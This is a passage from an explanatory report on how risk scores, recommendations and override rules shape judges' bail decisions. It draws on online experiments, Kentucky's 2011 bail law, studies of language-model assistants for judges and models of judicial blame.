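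An experiment with 225 online workers in three equal groups had a similar result. Those who saw only a description of the defendant predicted reoffending correctly 54.2% of the time. Accuracy was 51.0% for those who also saw the COMPAS score, and 53.5% for those who saw the score with a warning, modelled on the court's, about minority offenders. The differences between the groups are small enough to be chance. COMPAS was right 65.0% of the time, so people could have done better by following it. When the researchers asked participants how they had used the scores, nobody mentioned the warning.

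The basic weakness of a general warning is that it applies equally to every score. Suppose a judge and a tool disagree about 28 defendants, and the tool is right about 18 of them. If a warning persuades the judge to ignore the tool every time, she avoids ten mistakes but makes 18 new ones. To benefit, she would have to know which ten scores to distrust, and she can't learn that from a general warning.

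A warning about the particular case could be more useful. In Utah, for example, the software could not read some records from other states. If the clerk's staff know that a defendant has such a record, they could print the warning "This score leaves out a criminal record in Nevada." The judge could then look for the missing record and would have no reason to discount anyone else's score.

### Asking for the judge's own estimate first

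A court can ask the judge for her estimate before showing her the score, so that the score checks her first impression instead of shaping it. This is meant to prevent anchoring, which pulled judges' damages awards towards irrelevant numbers in the experiments by Guthrie and colleagues.

Risk scores can similarly influence online workers. In a follow-up to the experiment with the COMPAS warning, researchers secretly lowered the scores shown to one group of workers by up to three points and raised those shown to another by up to three. Both groups then gave their own ratings of the same 40 defendants. The average rating was 3.88 in the group shown lowered scores and 5.96 in the group shown raised ones.

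That shows how strongly a wrong score can influence people, but they had no way of knowing the scores were false. Anchoring becomes a problem when people move as far towards a bad score as towards a good one.

In *Human Decision Making with Machine Assistance*, Grgić-Hlača, Engel and Gummadi (2019) asked 103 online workers whether each of 50 real defendants would commit a crime within two years. After each answer, participants saw a computer's prediction and a note that the computer was right for 68% of people. They could then change their answer.

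Participants changed 390 of 5,150 answers, or 7.6%. That figure understates the advice's influence, because the computer agreed with their original answer in most cases. In the 1,458 cases where it disagreed, they switched to its answer 340 times, or 23%. In another 50 cases, people who had agreed with the computer switched away from its answer. Agreement with the computer rose from 71.7% to 77.3%, about the same increase as in the trials with judges in Utah and Dane County, though the task was quite different.

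Accuracy rose only from 60.2% to 61.6%. The table shows why, using figures worked out from the published totals. They are given per 1,000 answers, after subtracting switches away from the advice.

| When the computer disagreed and was… | Disagreements before the advice | Net switches to the computer's answer | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 181 | 35 | 19% |
| Wrong | 102 | 21 | 21% |

People were as willing to accept wrong advice as right advice. They became slightly more accurate only because the computer was right more often than they were when the two disagreed. Telling people after each case whether the defendant had reoffended made no measurable difference, and neither did paying them for correct answers. Paying them to follow the advice did make a difference. Each of these versions had only about 20 participants, so the results are weak evidence that feedback and payment for correct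 answers have no effect.

All the participants in that experiment gave their own answer first, so it can't show whether the order matters. Green and Chen did compare the two orders. They asked 1,156 online workers to estimate the chance that defendants would miss court or be rearrested, and 732 to estimate the chance that borrowers would default. Participants saw 40 cases each and answered in steps of ten percentage points. The researchers scored each answer with this formula:

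**score = 1 − (estimate − outcome)²**

The outcome is 1 if the defendant got into trouble and 0 if not. Someone who estimates a 20% risk gets 0.96 if the defendant stays out of trouble and 0.36 if he does not.

| What participants saw | Average score, bail | Average score, loans |
|---|---|---|
| No prediction | 0.750 | 0.757 |
| Prediction with the case | 0.774 | 0.802 |
| Prediction after their own estimate | 0.782 | 0.813 |
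| Prediction with the case, then the real outcome | 0.751 | 0.779 |
| *The tool's own predictions* | *0.803* | *0.823* |

Asking people for their own estimate before showing them the tool's prediction gave the best results in both settings. Adding an explanation, or filling in the prediction as the starting answer, did not give reliably different results from simply showing the prediction. Showing the real outcome after each case made people's estimates worse, apparently because they began to answer 0% or 100%, as if they could be certain what would happen.

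The advantage of estimating first is real but small. For bail, it was worth about as much as making the tool itself 1% better.

Someone who answered 30% for every defendant would have scored 0.781, almost exactly the same as the best group. Much of the improvement may therefore have come from people avoiding extreme answers rather than getting better at telling which defendants were risky.

Most of the gain also appeared before people saw the prediction for that case. Their first estimates averaged 0.772, compared with 0.750 among people who never saw a prediction. They seem to have learned from earlier cases roughly how the tool would rate someone. Judges who read printouts every week have probably learned this already, so they may gain less from the change.

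Estimating first may also reduce the unequal responses to Black and White defendants that Green and Chen found in their earlier experiment. When participants saw the prediction straight away, their final estimates, relative to that prediction, were 2.3 percentage points harsher for Black defendants than for White ones, compared with 0.6 points when they estimated first. But no format helped people judge how accurate the tool was or rely on it more when it was right.

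Another comparison of the two orders gave less clear results. Fogliato, Chouldechova and Lipton (2021), in *The Impact of Algorithmic Risk Assessments on Human Predictions*, found similar results whether online participants saw the prediction with the question or after making their own estimate. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) re-analysed their data and concluded that estimating first can improve how people rely on a tool, but doesn't necessarily help them tell when the tool's prediction is better than their own.

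None of these experiments tested the order on judges. A court could try it easily where judges decide online, as in Utah, by having the system ask for an estimate before it reveals the score. It would be harder in Dane County, where a commissioner would have to write down 20 to 40 estimates in a session. Both lawyers there would also already have the printout and could mention the score at any moment.

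### Showing the score only when it is likely to help

If people can't tell when to follow a score, a computer could try to decide when to show it. Noti and Chen (2022), in *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, built a system that does this. After a person reads about a defendant and enters an estimate, the system uses patterns in 6,250 earlier estimates by other people to assess whether the tool's prediction is likely to be closer to the truth than the person's estimate. It shows the prediction only if so.

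They tested it on 1,096 online workers, who each assessed 50 defendants. Everyone made an estimate before seeing the prediction, but the groups differed in when they saw it. The table uses the same scoring formula as before and counts any final estimate above 30% as "high risk".

| When people saw the prediction | Average score | Accepted it exactly when it differed from their own | Behaved, but rated high risk | Got into trouble, but rated low risk |
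|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.719 | – | 53% | 36% |
| Always | 0.770 | 31% | 38% | 42% |
| At random | 0.755 | 68% | 39% | 44% |
| When the system expected it to help | 0.781 | 74% | 23% | 51% |
| Only when it really was closer to the truth | 0.825 | 72% | 20% | 38% |

The system showed the prediction in 37% of cases, and its users scored better than people who always saw the prediction. The last row is an upper limit that no court could reach, because it required knowing what each defendant would do.

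People took the prediction more seriously when they saw it less often, which Noti and Chen call a scarcity effect. Even within the group that saw predictions at random, people who happened to see fewer accepted more of them. People may stop paying attention to something that appears every time, though the experiment did not test the reason.

The last column of the table is a serious drawback for bail. With selective advice, people rated 51% of the defendants who went on to get into trouble as low risk, compared with 42% when they always saw the prediction. The way the researchers trained the system probably explains this. Suppose that 100 defendants each have a 30% risk, which the tool predicts correctly, so 70 of them will behave:

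- If a person estimates 10%, that is closer than the tool's 30% to the outcome for the 70 who behave. The system learns to withhold the prediction, although the person has underestimated the risk.
- If a person estimates 60%, the tool's 30% is closer for the same 70. The system learns to show it.

For most defendants, then, the system would correct people who were too harsh but not those who were too lenient. A county might want that, but it should choose it openly as a policy. A county that doesn't want that could train the system to show the score whenever the judge's estimate is far above or below the score.

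Training such a system on judges would be harder than on online workers. It would need records of judges' estimates and of what the defendants then did, and these would be incomplete because of the selective outcomes problem. Defence lawyers might also object if the court withheld a low score that could have helped their client.

### Advice from language models

Language models can answer a judge's questions, which a printout cannot do. Most research so far has examined what they can do for lawyers or in place of judges. For example, Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues (*Building a Better Lawyer*, 2024) gave law students AI help and found that it can make legal work more efficient, but the students were not deciding cases.

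In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o, by now an old model, a simulated war crimes appeal that other researchers had earlier given to 31 US federal judges. Versions of the appeal varied how sympathetic the defendant seemed and whether the lower court had followed precedent. GPT-4o followed precedent regardless of sympathy, as law students had in the same experiment, while sympathy influenced the judges. If judges received advice from such a model, some of their disagreements with it would probably be about mercy rather than facts or law. The experiment can't show whether judges would follow that advice, because no judge saw the model's answer.

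The largest experiment with judges took place in Pakistan. For *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) worked with the country's judiciary to build an assistant called JudgeGPT, and randomly assigned 1,559 judges in 118 courts to three groups. The first got the assistant and training in how to use it, the second got the assistant and general training on technology and law, and the third got only the general training. Judges in the first group were more likely to adopt the assistant. This fits what happened in Pennsylvania, where judges ignored a tool that many of them barely knew existed.

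It remains unclear whether judges who adopt a language model as an assistant would follow its advice on bail. Measuring this would be harder than it is for the PSA, because a judge chooses when to consult an assistant and how to phrase the question. The PSA produces a recommendation for every defendant, whether or not the judge wants one. If a judge asks an assistant for reasons to detain Cole, gets some and detains him, her decision matches the answer, but she may have made up her mind before she asked. Researchers could avoid this problem by asking the model the same question in every case, recording its answer, and showing that answer to the judge in a random half of the cases.

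## Turning a score into a recommendation

In the Utah and Dane County trials, judges got the PSA's scores and its recommendation together, so neither trial can show which of the two changed their decisions. Evidence from Kentucky can help separate them. Bail judges there already had access to risk levels when, in June 2011, a new law added advice on how to act on those levels without changing the scoring. The advice followed automatically from the risk level, so if judges cared only about the prediction, it should not have affected their decisions.

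### The same risk level, with and without advice

Kentucky's tool was a checklist of 12 yes-or-no questions worth up to 24 points. If police had arrested Daniel Cole there in 2011, he would have scored 7 points for his pending case, 2 for the missed court date and 2 for his misdemeanor conviction, a total of 11. (This assumes car theft was not in one of the more serious classes of felony, which would have added a point.) If the pretrial officer had been unable to confirm his address or his means of support, Cole would have scored 3 more points, for a total of 14.

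| Points | Risk level | Advice before June 2011 | Advice from June 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | Low | None | No cash bail |
| 6–13 | Moderate | None | No cash bail |
| 14–24 | High | None | None |

*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) describes how judges made these decisions. Within 24 hours of a defendant's arrival at the jail, a pretrial officer phoned the judge and described the defendant and the alleged offence. The officer could mention the risk level but not the points behind it, and the judge decided within a few minutes. The new law, House Bill 463, made the risk level a compulsory part of the call. A judge who wanted cash bail despite the advice had to give a reason, but a brief one such as "flight risk" was enough.

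Defendants in Kentucky who cannot afford cash bail cannot hire a bondsman, because the state bans commercial bail bonds. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) describes a man arrested in 2018 on drug, gun and traffic charges who spent 83 days in jail before trial because he could not pay $7,500.

The legislature chose a lenient cut-off in response to a sharp rise in incarceration. Albright studied about 131,000 first bail decisions from March 2011 to June 2013. In 90% of them the defendant had a low or moderate risk level, but before the law, judges had released only 32% of defendants without cash bail. A cut-off that matched judges' existing practice would have recommended release only for scores below 4.

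### Separating the advice from everything else

Besides reforming bail, House Bill 463 required police to issue citations for many misdemeanors instead of making arrests, which changed the mix of people coming before judges. Albright dropped the offenses affected by that change, then estimated the effect of the advice in two ways.

One method compared low- and moderate-risk defendants with high-risk defendants, for whom the law recommended nothing. Release without cash bail rose by about 15 percentage points among low- and moderate-risk defendants, relative to high-risk ones. That is an increase of about half, since judges had previously released 31% of the low- and moderate-risk group this way. A general rise in leniency that summer would not easily explain the difference, because it should have benefited both groups.

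The other approach was to compare defendants just below and just above the cut-off, as Stevenson and Doleac did in Virginia. In Albright's study, judges after June 2011 received advice to release a person with 13 points but no such advice for a person with 14. The person with 13 points also had a better label, "moderate" instead of "high", and was less likely to have a felony conviction. Both differences existed before the law, so Albright subtracted the earlier gap in release rates from the later one. The table also shows the lower cut-off, where the label changes from "low" to "moderate" but the advice stays the same.

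| Cut-off | Gap in release without cash bail, before the law | Gap after the law | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate or high (13 or 14 points) | 6.5 points | 12.7 points | 6.2 points |
| Low or moderate (5 or 6 points) | 7.9 points | 9.9 points | 2.0 points |

Judges released only 16% of defendants with 14 points without cash bail, so 6.2 points is an increase of nearly 40%.

Some of that may be due to the label. Before the law, officers did not have to mention the risk level, and some judges may have started to hear it only in June 2011. At the lower cut-off, the label made a difference of 7.9 points before the law and 9.9 afterwards, which suggests that judges had already been using risk levels in about 80% of cases. At the upper cut-off, the label's effect could have been at most 8.1 points, which is 6.5 divided by 0.8. If the label began to affect another fifth of cases after the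 law, it would explain up to 1.6 of the 6.2 points. This leaves between 4.6 and 6.2 points for the advice alone, or an increase of roughly 30% to 40%.

That range is too narrow because it treats each estimate as exact. The figures from before the law come from less than three months of cases, and the 2.0-point change at the lower cut-off could be due to chance. The 50% increase that McKay reports for defendants near the cut-off comes from an earlier version of the analysis.

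The lower cut-off also gives an estimate of how a label affects real bail decisions, which most research on wording lacks. After the law took effect, calling a borderline defendant "low" risk instead of "moderate" raised the chance of release without cash bail by about ten percentage points, although the advice was the same for both labels.

Albright's last check covers people charged with a misdemeanor who had no risk points. They had no criminal record, pending case or missed court dates, so judges hardly needed a risk level to see that they were low risk. But their rate of release without cash bail still rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66%. New information about risk is unlikely to explain that increase.

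### A judge who expects to take the blame

Albright proposes that the advice changed what judges had to fear. In this model, a judge compares the blame she can expect from each decision:

**expected blame for release = chance of misconduct × blame for misconduct**

**expected blame for cash bail = chance of detention × blame for detention**

The judge sets cash bail if it carries less expected blame than release. The model assumes that nobody blames her when a defendant posts bail and then gets into trouble, because her strictness will look justified. It also assumes that nobody blames her for a release that goes well.

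Suppose that Cole has a 20% chance of misconduct if the judge releases him, and a 50% chance of staying in jail if she sets cash bail. She would get 4 units of blame for misconduct after release and 1 unit for detention. Now suppose the legislature recommends release, which halves her blame for misconduct because she can say she followed the recommendation.

| | Expected blame for release | Expected blame for cash bail | Decision |
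|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | 20% × 4 = 0.8 | 50% × 1 = 0.5 | Cash bail |
| Advice to release | 20% × 2 = 0.4 | 50% × 1 = 0.5 | Release |

Her estimate of Cole's risk is 20% in both rows, but the advice raises the level of risk she will accept. Without it, she sets cash bail for anyone whose risk is above 12.5%, since 12.5% × 4 is 0.5. With it, she sets cash bail only above 25%. The advice therefore makes no difference to a defendant with a risk of 5%, whom she would have released anyway, or to one with a risk of 40%, who would get cash bail in either case.

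The Kentucky results match this model's predictions. Release without cash bail rose by 10 to 20 percentage points at every score from 0 to 13 and hardly changed for high-risk defendants. Albright (2024), in a draft of the same paper, called the protection "reputational cover". Anecdotes support this idea, such as a report that New York City judges routinely said in court that they were releasing people only because the law forced them to.

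Advice to detain might have the opposite effect, making a failed release more damaging to the judge. Albright cites the Milwaukee district attorney, who faced calls for removal after a man given low bail committed a lethal crime. Part of the criticism was that the bail did not fit the man's risk assessment. Kentucky's law never recommended cash bail, so its results can't test this half of the theory.

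They also can't prove the other half, because nobody measured blame. Albright shows convincingly that advice matters apart from the prediction, but at least three other mechanisms could produce the same figures:

- **Information about the labels.** Judges heard "moderate" with no percentage attached. A judge who took it to mean a 40% risk might conclude from the legislature's advice that it meant much less. This is harder to believe of defendants with no points.
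- **Respect for the legislature.** A judge may think that elected lawmakers are entitled to decide how much risk the public should bear, and apply their standard without worrying about her own reputation.
- **Effort.** Setting cash bail against the advice now required a reason. Even a two-word reason is more trouble than none, and having to say it aloud may make a judge notice that she doesn't have a good one.

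An experiment could help by attributing the same advice to the legislature in some cases and to a junior court employee in others. The employee's advice would give judges much less protection but take just as much effort to reject.

### Is the advice a nudge?

A nudge changes how a choice is presented while leaving every option open and the material incentives nearly unchanged. Kentucky's law left every option open, since a judge could still set cash bail for anyone by saying "flight risk". But if Albright is right about blame, the advice also changed judges' incentives by protecting them from the consequences of a mistake. That protection matters to a judge who wants to keep her job, so the advice would be more than a nudge.

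If the effect came from having to give a reason, the law was an ordinary nudge. It made release the default and the alternative slightly harder to choose. Both explanations could be true, with different judges responding to different parts of the law.

Whether the recommendation works as a default or as protection from blame matters in practice to a county that hopes to copy Kentucky. A default should work even if nobody outside the courtroom knows about it, but protection from blame works only if the public has heard of the recommendation and accepts that somebody else shares the responsibility. If a release goes wrong, a table drawn up by a committee that no voter has heard of may give the judge very little protection.

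### When advice crowds out what the judge knows

A judge who has a personal reason to follow the recommendation will sometimes follow it against her better judgment. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) models the consequences mathematically. In the model, the judge has private information, and a designer decides when the tool recommends release or detention. The two agree about how bad each kind of mistake is, except that a mistake is worse for the judge if she made it by going against the recommendation.

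Suppose that jailing someone who would have behaved does 1 unit of harm, and releasing someone who gets into trouble does 4. Release is then the better choice if the risk of trouble is below 1 ÷ (1 + 4), or 20%. Now suppose the tool recommends detaining a defendant, Cole. If the judge releases him anyway and he gets into trouble, she will face criticism that she counts as another 5 units of harm. She will therefore release him only if his risk is below 1 ÷ (1 + 4 + 5), or 10%. If Cole's lawyer brings hospital records that persuade her his risk is only 15%, she should release him, but she will jail him despite the records.

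In the model, this extra penalty can never improve decisions, and it can do so much damage that judges would do better with no recommendation. It can come from outside critics, but McLaughlin and Spiess also derive it from loss aversion, the tendency to feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain. A judge who treats the recommended decision as her starting point will feel a worse result more strongly than an equally large improvement.

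The main version of the model fits advice to detain better than Kentucky's advice to release. A judge who goes against advice to release sets cash bail, and the possible mistake is jailing someone who would have behaved if released. McLaughlin and Spiess point out that the judge may face no scrutiny for this mistake, because it is never discovered. Albright's model avoids the problem because the advice removes blame for a failed release instead of adding blame for a needless detention.

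McLaughlin and Spiess also analyse a small fixed penalty for every departure from the advice, however the decision turns out. Having to give a reason is one such penalty. With the same figures as before, a fixed penalty of 0.5 for rejecting advice to release would raise the judge's cut-off from 20% to (1 + 0.5) ÷ 5, or 30%. So a minor inconvenience could also account for much of what happened in Kentucky.

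### The best advice may differ from the best decision

McLaughlin and Spiess show that when a judge has information of her own, it is generally a mistake for a tool to recommend the decision that would be best if the tool decided alone. This holds even if the judge faces no added penalty for disagreeing.

In one of their examples, the judge and the tool each see half of the relevant information, as a number between 0 and 1. All values are equally likely, and the defendant gets into trouble if the two numbers add up to 1 or more. As before, a needless detention counts as a loss of 1 and a failed release as a loss of 4. The table assumes that the judge knows how the advice works and makes the best use of it.

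| What the judge receives | Average cost per defendant |
|---|---|
| No advice | 0.40 |
| Advice to release if the tool's number is 0.2 or less, otherwise to detain | 0.27 |
| Advice to release if the tool's number is 0.5 or less, otherwise to detain | 0.20 |
| Advice to release up to one-third, to detain above two-thirds, and none in between | 0.13 |

If the tool decided alone, it would release only people with a score of 0.2 or less, because failed releases are so harmful. If it used the same cut-off to advise a judge, she would hear "detain" for 80% of defendants and learn little about any of them. Recommending release for half of defendants and detention for the other half would give her more information to combine with what she already knows, and adding a neutral category in the middle would give her still more.

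The neutral category also helps if judges are afraid to go against advice, because it gives them none in borderline cases, where their private information is most likely to change the decision. McLaughlin and Spiess prove that with a well-chosen neutral category, the judge and the tool together do at least as well as the better of the two would alone. They also conclude that if judges are reluctant to reject one kind of advice, such as advice to detain, the tool should usually give that advice less often.

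They suggest that a tool that shows scores should withhold those in the middle of the range. Noti and Chen's system instead withheld a score when it predicted that the score would be less accurate than the person's own estimate.

Some experimental evidence supports designing advice around what people already know. *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human-AI Complementarity* (2024) reports an online experiment in which participants made hypothetical hiring decisions for a reward. Those given advice designed to complement their private information did better than those given advice based simply on the best prediction, and better than either people or the algorithm alone.

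The theory assumes that judges understand what each recommendation implies about risk and combine it correctly with everything else they know about the case, but they might not. In the mid-Atlantic city that Angelova and colleagues studied, most judges combined the two badly enough to do worse than the tool. A bail court that adopted a neutral category would give judges more freedom in borderline cases, and it should check how they use it.

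### How long the effect lasted

Megan Stevenson studied the same Kentucky law in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018) and reached a gloomier conclusion. According to The Intercept (2020), she found that release without cash bail rose by 13 percentage points in the first months, close to Albright's 15, but more than half of the increase had disappeared by the beginning of 2016. According to a brief from the American Constitution Society (2018), the reforms in Kentucky and Virginia had little or no effect on incarceration.

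These findings are compatible with Albright's, because Albright's cases end in June 2013 and would not show a later decline. Kentucky replaced its checklist with the PSA in July 2013, so some of the decline may be due to the new tool. Albright's method needs the scoring to stay the same, so it could not have separated the tool's effect from other causes of the decline.

The studies also measure different outcomes. Release without cash bail is the judge's decision, while incarceration also depends on who can pay. Suppose that before the advice, judges release 31 of 100 low- and moderate-risk defendants without cash bail and set bail for the other 69, of whom 40 pay and 29 stay in jail. After the advice, judges release 46 without cash bail. If 12 of the extra 15 would have paid anyway, the number in jail falls only from 29 to 26. The advice changes the decision for 15 people but keeps only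 three out of jail. The other 12 keep their money, which helps them but doesn't reduce the county's jail population.

The decline is hard to explain with the simplest version of the blame theory, under which the legislature's advice should protect judges for as long as it stands. Judges may have learned that the public blamed them anyway. Or the advice may have worked partly because it was new, as seems to have happened with the tool in Virginia, and become less effective once the phone calls were routine. Albright's estimate shows what advice can do over two years, but it isn't a sound basis for forecasting the effect in the fifth year.

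Albright summarises a 2024 working paper by David Hausman on US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which uses a risk tool in deciding whom to detain. After the tool stopped recommending release, the release rate fell by 50%. That is roughly the size of the increase in Kentucky, but the tool's predictions changed at the same time, which may explain part of the fall. Staff at an enforcement agency may also follow its tool more closely than independent judges follow a legislature's advice. The result is mostly useful as a reminder that changing a tool's recommendations can increase detention as well as reduce it.

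### Who should draw the line

Kentucky chose its cut-off of 14 as a matter of policy; the data did not require it. With the same checklist and predictions, a cut-off of 2 would have recommended release for fewer people than judges were already releasing. Albright calls this kind of advice "algorithmic social engineering", a term taken from a 2020 paper of that title by the economist Bo Cowgill and Stevenson. The designer starts from a prediction and adjusts the recommendation to serve a policy.

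Somebody has to set the cutoff that turns a score into a recommendation. If the legislature doesn't, each judge will, and Cole's chances will depend on which judge takes the call. Judges also have a reason to set it in the wrong place, because they risk blame mostly for releases that go badly. Lawmakers can correct for that in a public statute, and voters who dislike the result can vote them out. McLaughlin and Spiess accept that when the designer and the judge disagree about how bad each kind of mistake is, the judge's reluctance to depart from advice may improve decisions, even though it keeps her from using some of what she knows.

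That argument measures improvement by the designer's values, which is what opponents dispute. A judge has a duty to the person in front of her, and she may have good reasons to weigh a threatened witness or a lost job differently from the legislature. A judge who hears a risk level followed by "no cash bail" could also easily assume that researchers have found release to be safe for such people, when they have found only how risky those people are compared with others. Commissioner Hanson recognized the difference in Dane County, but others may not. Equal advice also did not bring equal benefits in Kentucky, where the racial gap in release grew.

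A recommendation can also make it unclear who is responsible when a release goes wrong. The judge can say that she followed it, and the legislature can say that she was free to ignore it. Albright describes a similar defence from a company whose health-care algorithm turned out to be racially biased. The company said its recommendation was "just one of many data elements" that doctors were meant to consider. The Kentucky results make that a poor excuse, because judges there had plenty of other information and were free to disagree, and the advice still changed their decisions.

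The case for letting elected officials set the cutoff is stronger, as long as they don't change the prediction. Suppose a county thinks its judges jail too many people like Cole. It could report his 20% risk as 12%, or report 20% and recommend release. Either might get him out, but reporting the true figure lets the judge accept it and still reject the county's policy. If she sees the false figure, she can't weigh his real risk against anything else she knows, and if she discovers the change, she will have no reason to believe the next score.

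The printout should therefore keep the two apart and name whoever is responsible for the second:

*Of every 100 people with this score whom the county released, 20 missed court. The county board recommends release without cash bail when that number is below 25.*

The board should also publish its reasons for choosing 25, how many more people it expects judges to release, and how many more missed court dates it is willing to accept. Naming the board makes it harder to mistake the policy for a scientific finding. It also lets the judge share the blame with the board, which may be much of why such advice works.

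## Setting rules for overrides and testing them

Even if Daniel Cole's printout shows that the county board recommends release, the commissioner can still set cash bail. Depending on the court's rule for overrides, she may have to give a reason aloud, write one down for a colleague to check, or get permission, or she may not have to do anything further. Courts and other agencies already use several of these rules, but there is very little evidence about which lead to better decisions.

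### Free overrides and stated reasons

Letting judges override a risk score without explanation adds no work and lets them act at once on a fact such as a documented hospital stay, but the court never learns their reasons. Giving judges the final decision worked better than automatic recommendations in Dane County, but most judges in the mid-Atlantic city did worse than their tool.

Requiring judges to give a reason for an override should help, but in Kentucky they could meet that requirement by saying "flight risk" over the phone. That phrase doesn't explain why the judge disagrees with the tool, which has already estimated the chance that the defendant will miss court. A court could instead require the judge to name a fact, such as "gave the arresting officer a false name", and say whether the score already counts it.

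Stating the reasons for an override need not take long. Dane County's commissioners overrode the recommendation in about a quarter of the cases in which they had the printout, or roughly seven in a session of 30. Spending half a minute on each would add less than four minutes to the session.

The court also has to decide which overrides need a reason. In the earlier example based on McLaughlin and Spiess's model, a judge with no reason to write releases anyone whose risk is below 20%. If giving a reason bothers her as much as half a needless detention, the same rule has opposite effects on different defendants:

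| Recommendation | Judge releases if the risk is below |
|---|---|
| Release, and a reason needed to set cash bail | 30% |
| Detain, and a reason needed to release | 10% |

A county that mainly wants fewer needless detentions should require judges to explain an override only when it is harsher than the tool's recommendation. If judges must explain every override, they may become stricter with people the tool recommends detaining.

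### Written reasons and review

It is harder for judges to give a reason thoughtlessly when they must write it down and a second person will read it, but this also takes more time. If each reason takes two minutes, seven overrides add 14 minutes to a session that now lasts 90 to 150 minutes, and the reviewer needs time as well. Review must also be quick to help the defendant. If the presiding judge doesn't read Friday's harsh overrides until Monday, Cole will already have spent the weekend in jail.

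Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, requires staff who use a risk tool to screen reports of child neglect to justify an override in writing and get a supervisor's approval. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) lists this requirement among the practices that researchers still need to evaluate.

Such a review covers only overrides. A judge who follows a bad recommendation never has to explain herself, so the easiest way to avoid the paperwork is to agree. A court can reduce this incentive by also requiring written reasons in a small random sample of cases where the judge followed the tool, and by hiding the tool's recommendation from the reviewer. The reviewer should also look for stock phrases, because a judge who gives the same sentence as the reason for 40 overrides tells the court little more than if she had written "flight risk".

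### Limits on overrides

In *Overriding (In)justice*, Riley (2024) explains that Virginia's guidelines tell pretrial officers, who assess defendants and report to the judge, not to override more than 15% of the tool's recommendations. An officer with 200 cases a year could override 30. If she reached 30 in October, she would have to follow the tool in November even if hospital records gave her a reason to override it.

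Officers can get around the limit by leaving the recommendation as it is and adding a note about "aggravating" or "mitigating" circumstances, which the judge reads along with the recommendation. The statistics then show that the officer complied.

Some European data protection authorities have the opposite concern. Green cites their warning that regulators should treat decisions as fully automated if people agree with an algorithm too often. An agency can look better under that approach by overriding more, while an officer in Virginia looks better by overriding less, but neither rate measures whether the overrides were good.

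A narrower rule could limit particular overrides, such as by forbidding cash bail for people with the lowest scores unless a second judge agrees. The history of bail law gives some reason to doubt that judges would change much. In *Reforming Pretrial Decision-Making*, Gouldin (2020) notes that federal and state statutes make release on recognizance the default, yet judges' use of it fell significantly over several decades while detention rose sharply. Judges also have many options between freedom and jail. A judge barred from setting bail for Cole could order an electronic monitor or a curfew instead, and a court that counted only bail would think the limit had worked.

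A limit on overrides could also face a legal challenge. The supreme courts of Wisconsin and Indiana both allowed risk tools at sentencing partly because judges remained free to decide how much weight to give them. If a court rule took away that freedom, a defendant could argue that this reason for allowing the tool no longer applied. A legislature can avoid the problem by restricting cash bail for certain charges, regardless of the risk score.

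Any rule that discourages overrides assumes that the score is worth following. In a 2025 study of 4,570 PSA cases from Pennington County, South Dakota, Policy Research found that the failure-to-appear score did not distinguish people who were more likely to miss court from those who were less likely to. The new-arrest score did better, but both scores predicted less well for Native American defendants than for White ones. The researchers advised the county to clarify its override procedures and monitor their effects. In such a county, a rule that made it hard to depart from recommendations based on the failure-to-appear score would push judges to follow a prediction with little value.

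### Feedback on past decisions

Sending judges the results of their past decisions does not limit their discretion. The main burden is matching court records to later arrests. In the online experiments, showing people the outcome after each case did not help, and in one it made their estimates worse. A summary of many cases should be less likely to cause an overreaction than a single outcome, but those experiments did not test summaries.

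Because of the selective outcomes problem, the only mistakes in such a report would be failed releases, so a judge might conclude that she should jail more people. A fairer report would compare each result with what the scores predicted, as in this invented example:

| Judge's decision | People | Missed court | Number the scores predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released, as recommended | 300 | 54 | 60 |
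| Released, against the recommendation | 50 | 18 | 20 |
| Set cash bail against the recommendation, and the person stayed in jail | 40 | Unknown | 8, if released |

Of the 50 people she released through lenient overrides, 18 missed court, slightly fewer than the 20 their scores predicted. Without that comparison, the 18 would alarm most judges. The last row also shows that about 32 of the 40 people she kept in jail would probably have come to court, which she would never otherwise learn. That estimate would be too high if she had good reasons for thinking these 40 were riskier than their scores indicated.

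Fifty overrides are also too few to show whether she is better than the tool. With 18 failures in 50, the true failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 23% to 49%. A court that sends such reports should include this range so that judges don't mistake luck for skill.

### Should every judge have the same rule?

A single rule for all judges works poorly if a few override well and most do not, which seems to be the situation in the mid-Atlantic city. Suppose ten judges make 100 overrides each in a year. Compared with following the tool at the same release rate, nine of them cause three extra failures each, and the tenth prevents six. Banning overrides for all ten would prevent 27 failures but cause six, a net reduction of 21. Banning them for only the other nine would reduce failures by 27.

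To do that, the court would have to identify the tenth judge. If a judge releases 500 people in a year and 15% of them get into trouble, the margin of error on her rate is about three percentage points, which is larger than the average gap of 2.4 points between judges and the tool in that city. Halving the margin would take four times as many cases, and by then she might have retired or changed her habits.

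Taking discretion away from only some judges also raises objections of principle. Cole could complain that one judge had the power to jail him and the judge in the next courtroom did not, although the facts and the law were the same. The outcome of his case already depends partly on which judge he happens to get, but this would make the difference official policy. A presiding judge who took away a colleague's discretion because of her past rulings would also come close to punishing her for them, which threatens her independence. Where judges stand for election, opponents would probably use the list of judges who had lost their discretion in campaign advertisements.

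Judges would also have a reason to protect their ratings. If a rating depended on misconduct among the people a judge released, the safest choice would be to release fewer people. Comparing each judge with the tool at the same release rate removes most of that incentive but makes the rating harder to explain to the judges.

It seems better to apply the same rule to all judges, one that mainly prevents weak overrides. In the mid-Atlantic city, for example, the less skilled judges put too much weight on an out-of-state address or a missing telephone number. A court that found the same in its own records could decide that neither fact is enough to justify a harsh override. The better judges would lose almost nothing, and the court would not have to identify them.

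### Overrides before the judge sees the case

These rules all concern judges, but other people may have changed the recommendation before a judge sees it. Riley interviewed 74 people who work on pretrial cases, 48 of them in Virginia, and visited eight jurisdictions. Virginia's tool, unlike the PSA, relies partly on an interview in jail, so pretrial officers have to interpret the answers.

Two officers in the same agency disagreed about what counts as having a job. One accepted 20 hours of work a week, including informal work, while the other required 30 and did not count odd jobs. The state's manual also counts a history of drug abuse without specifying how far back to look.

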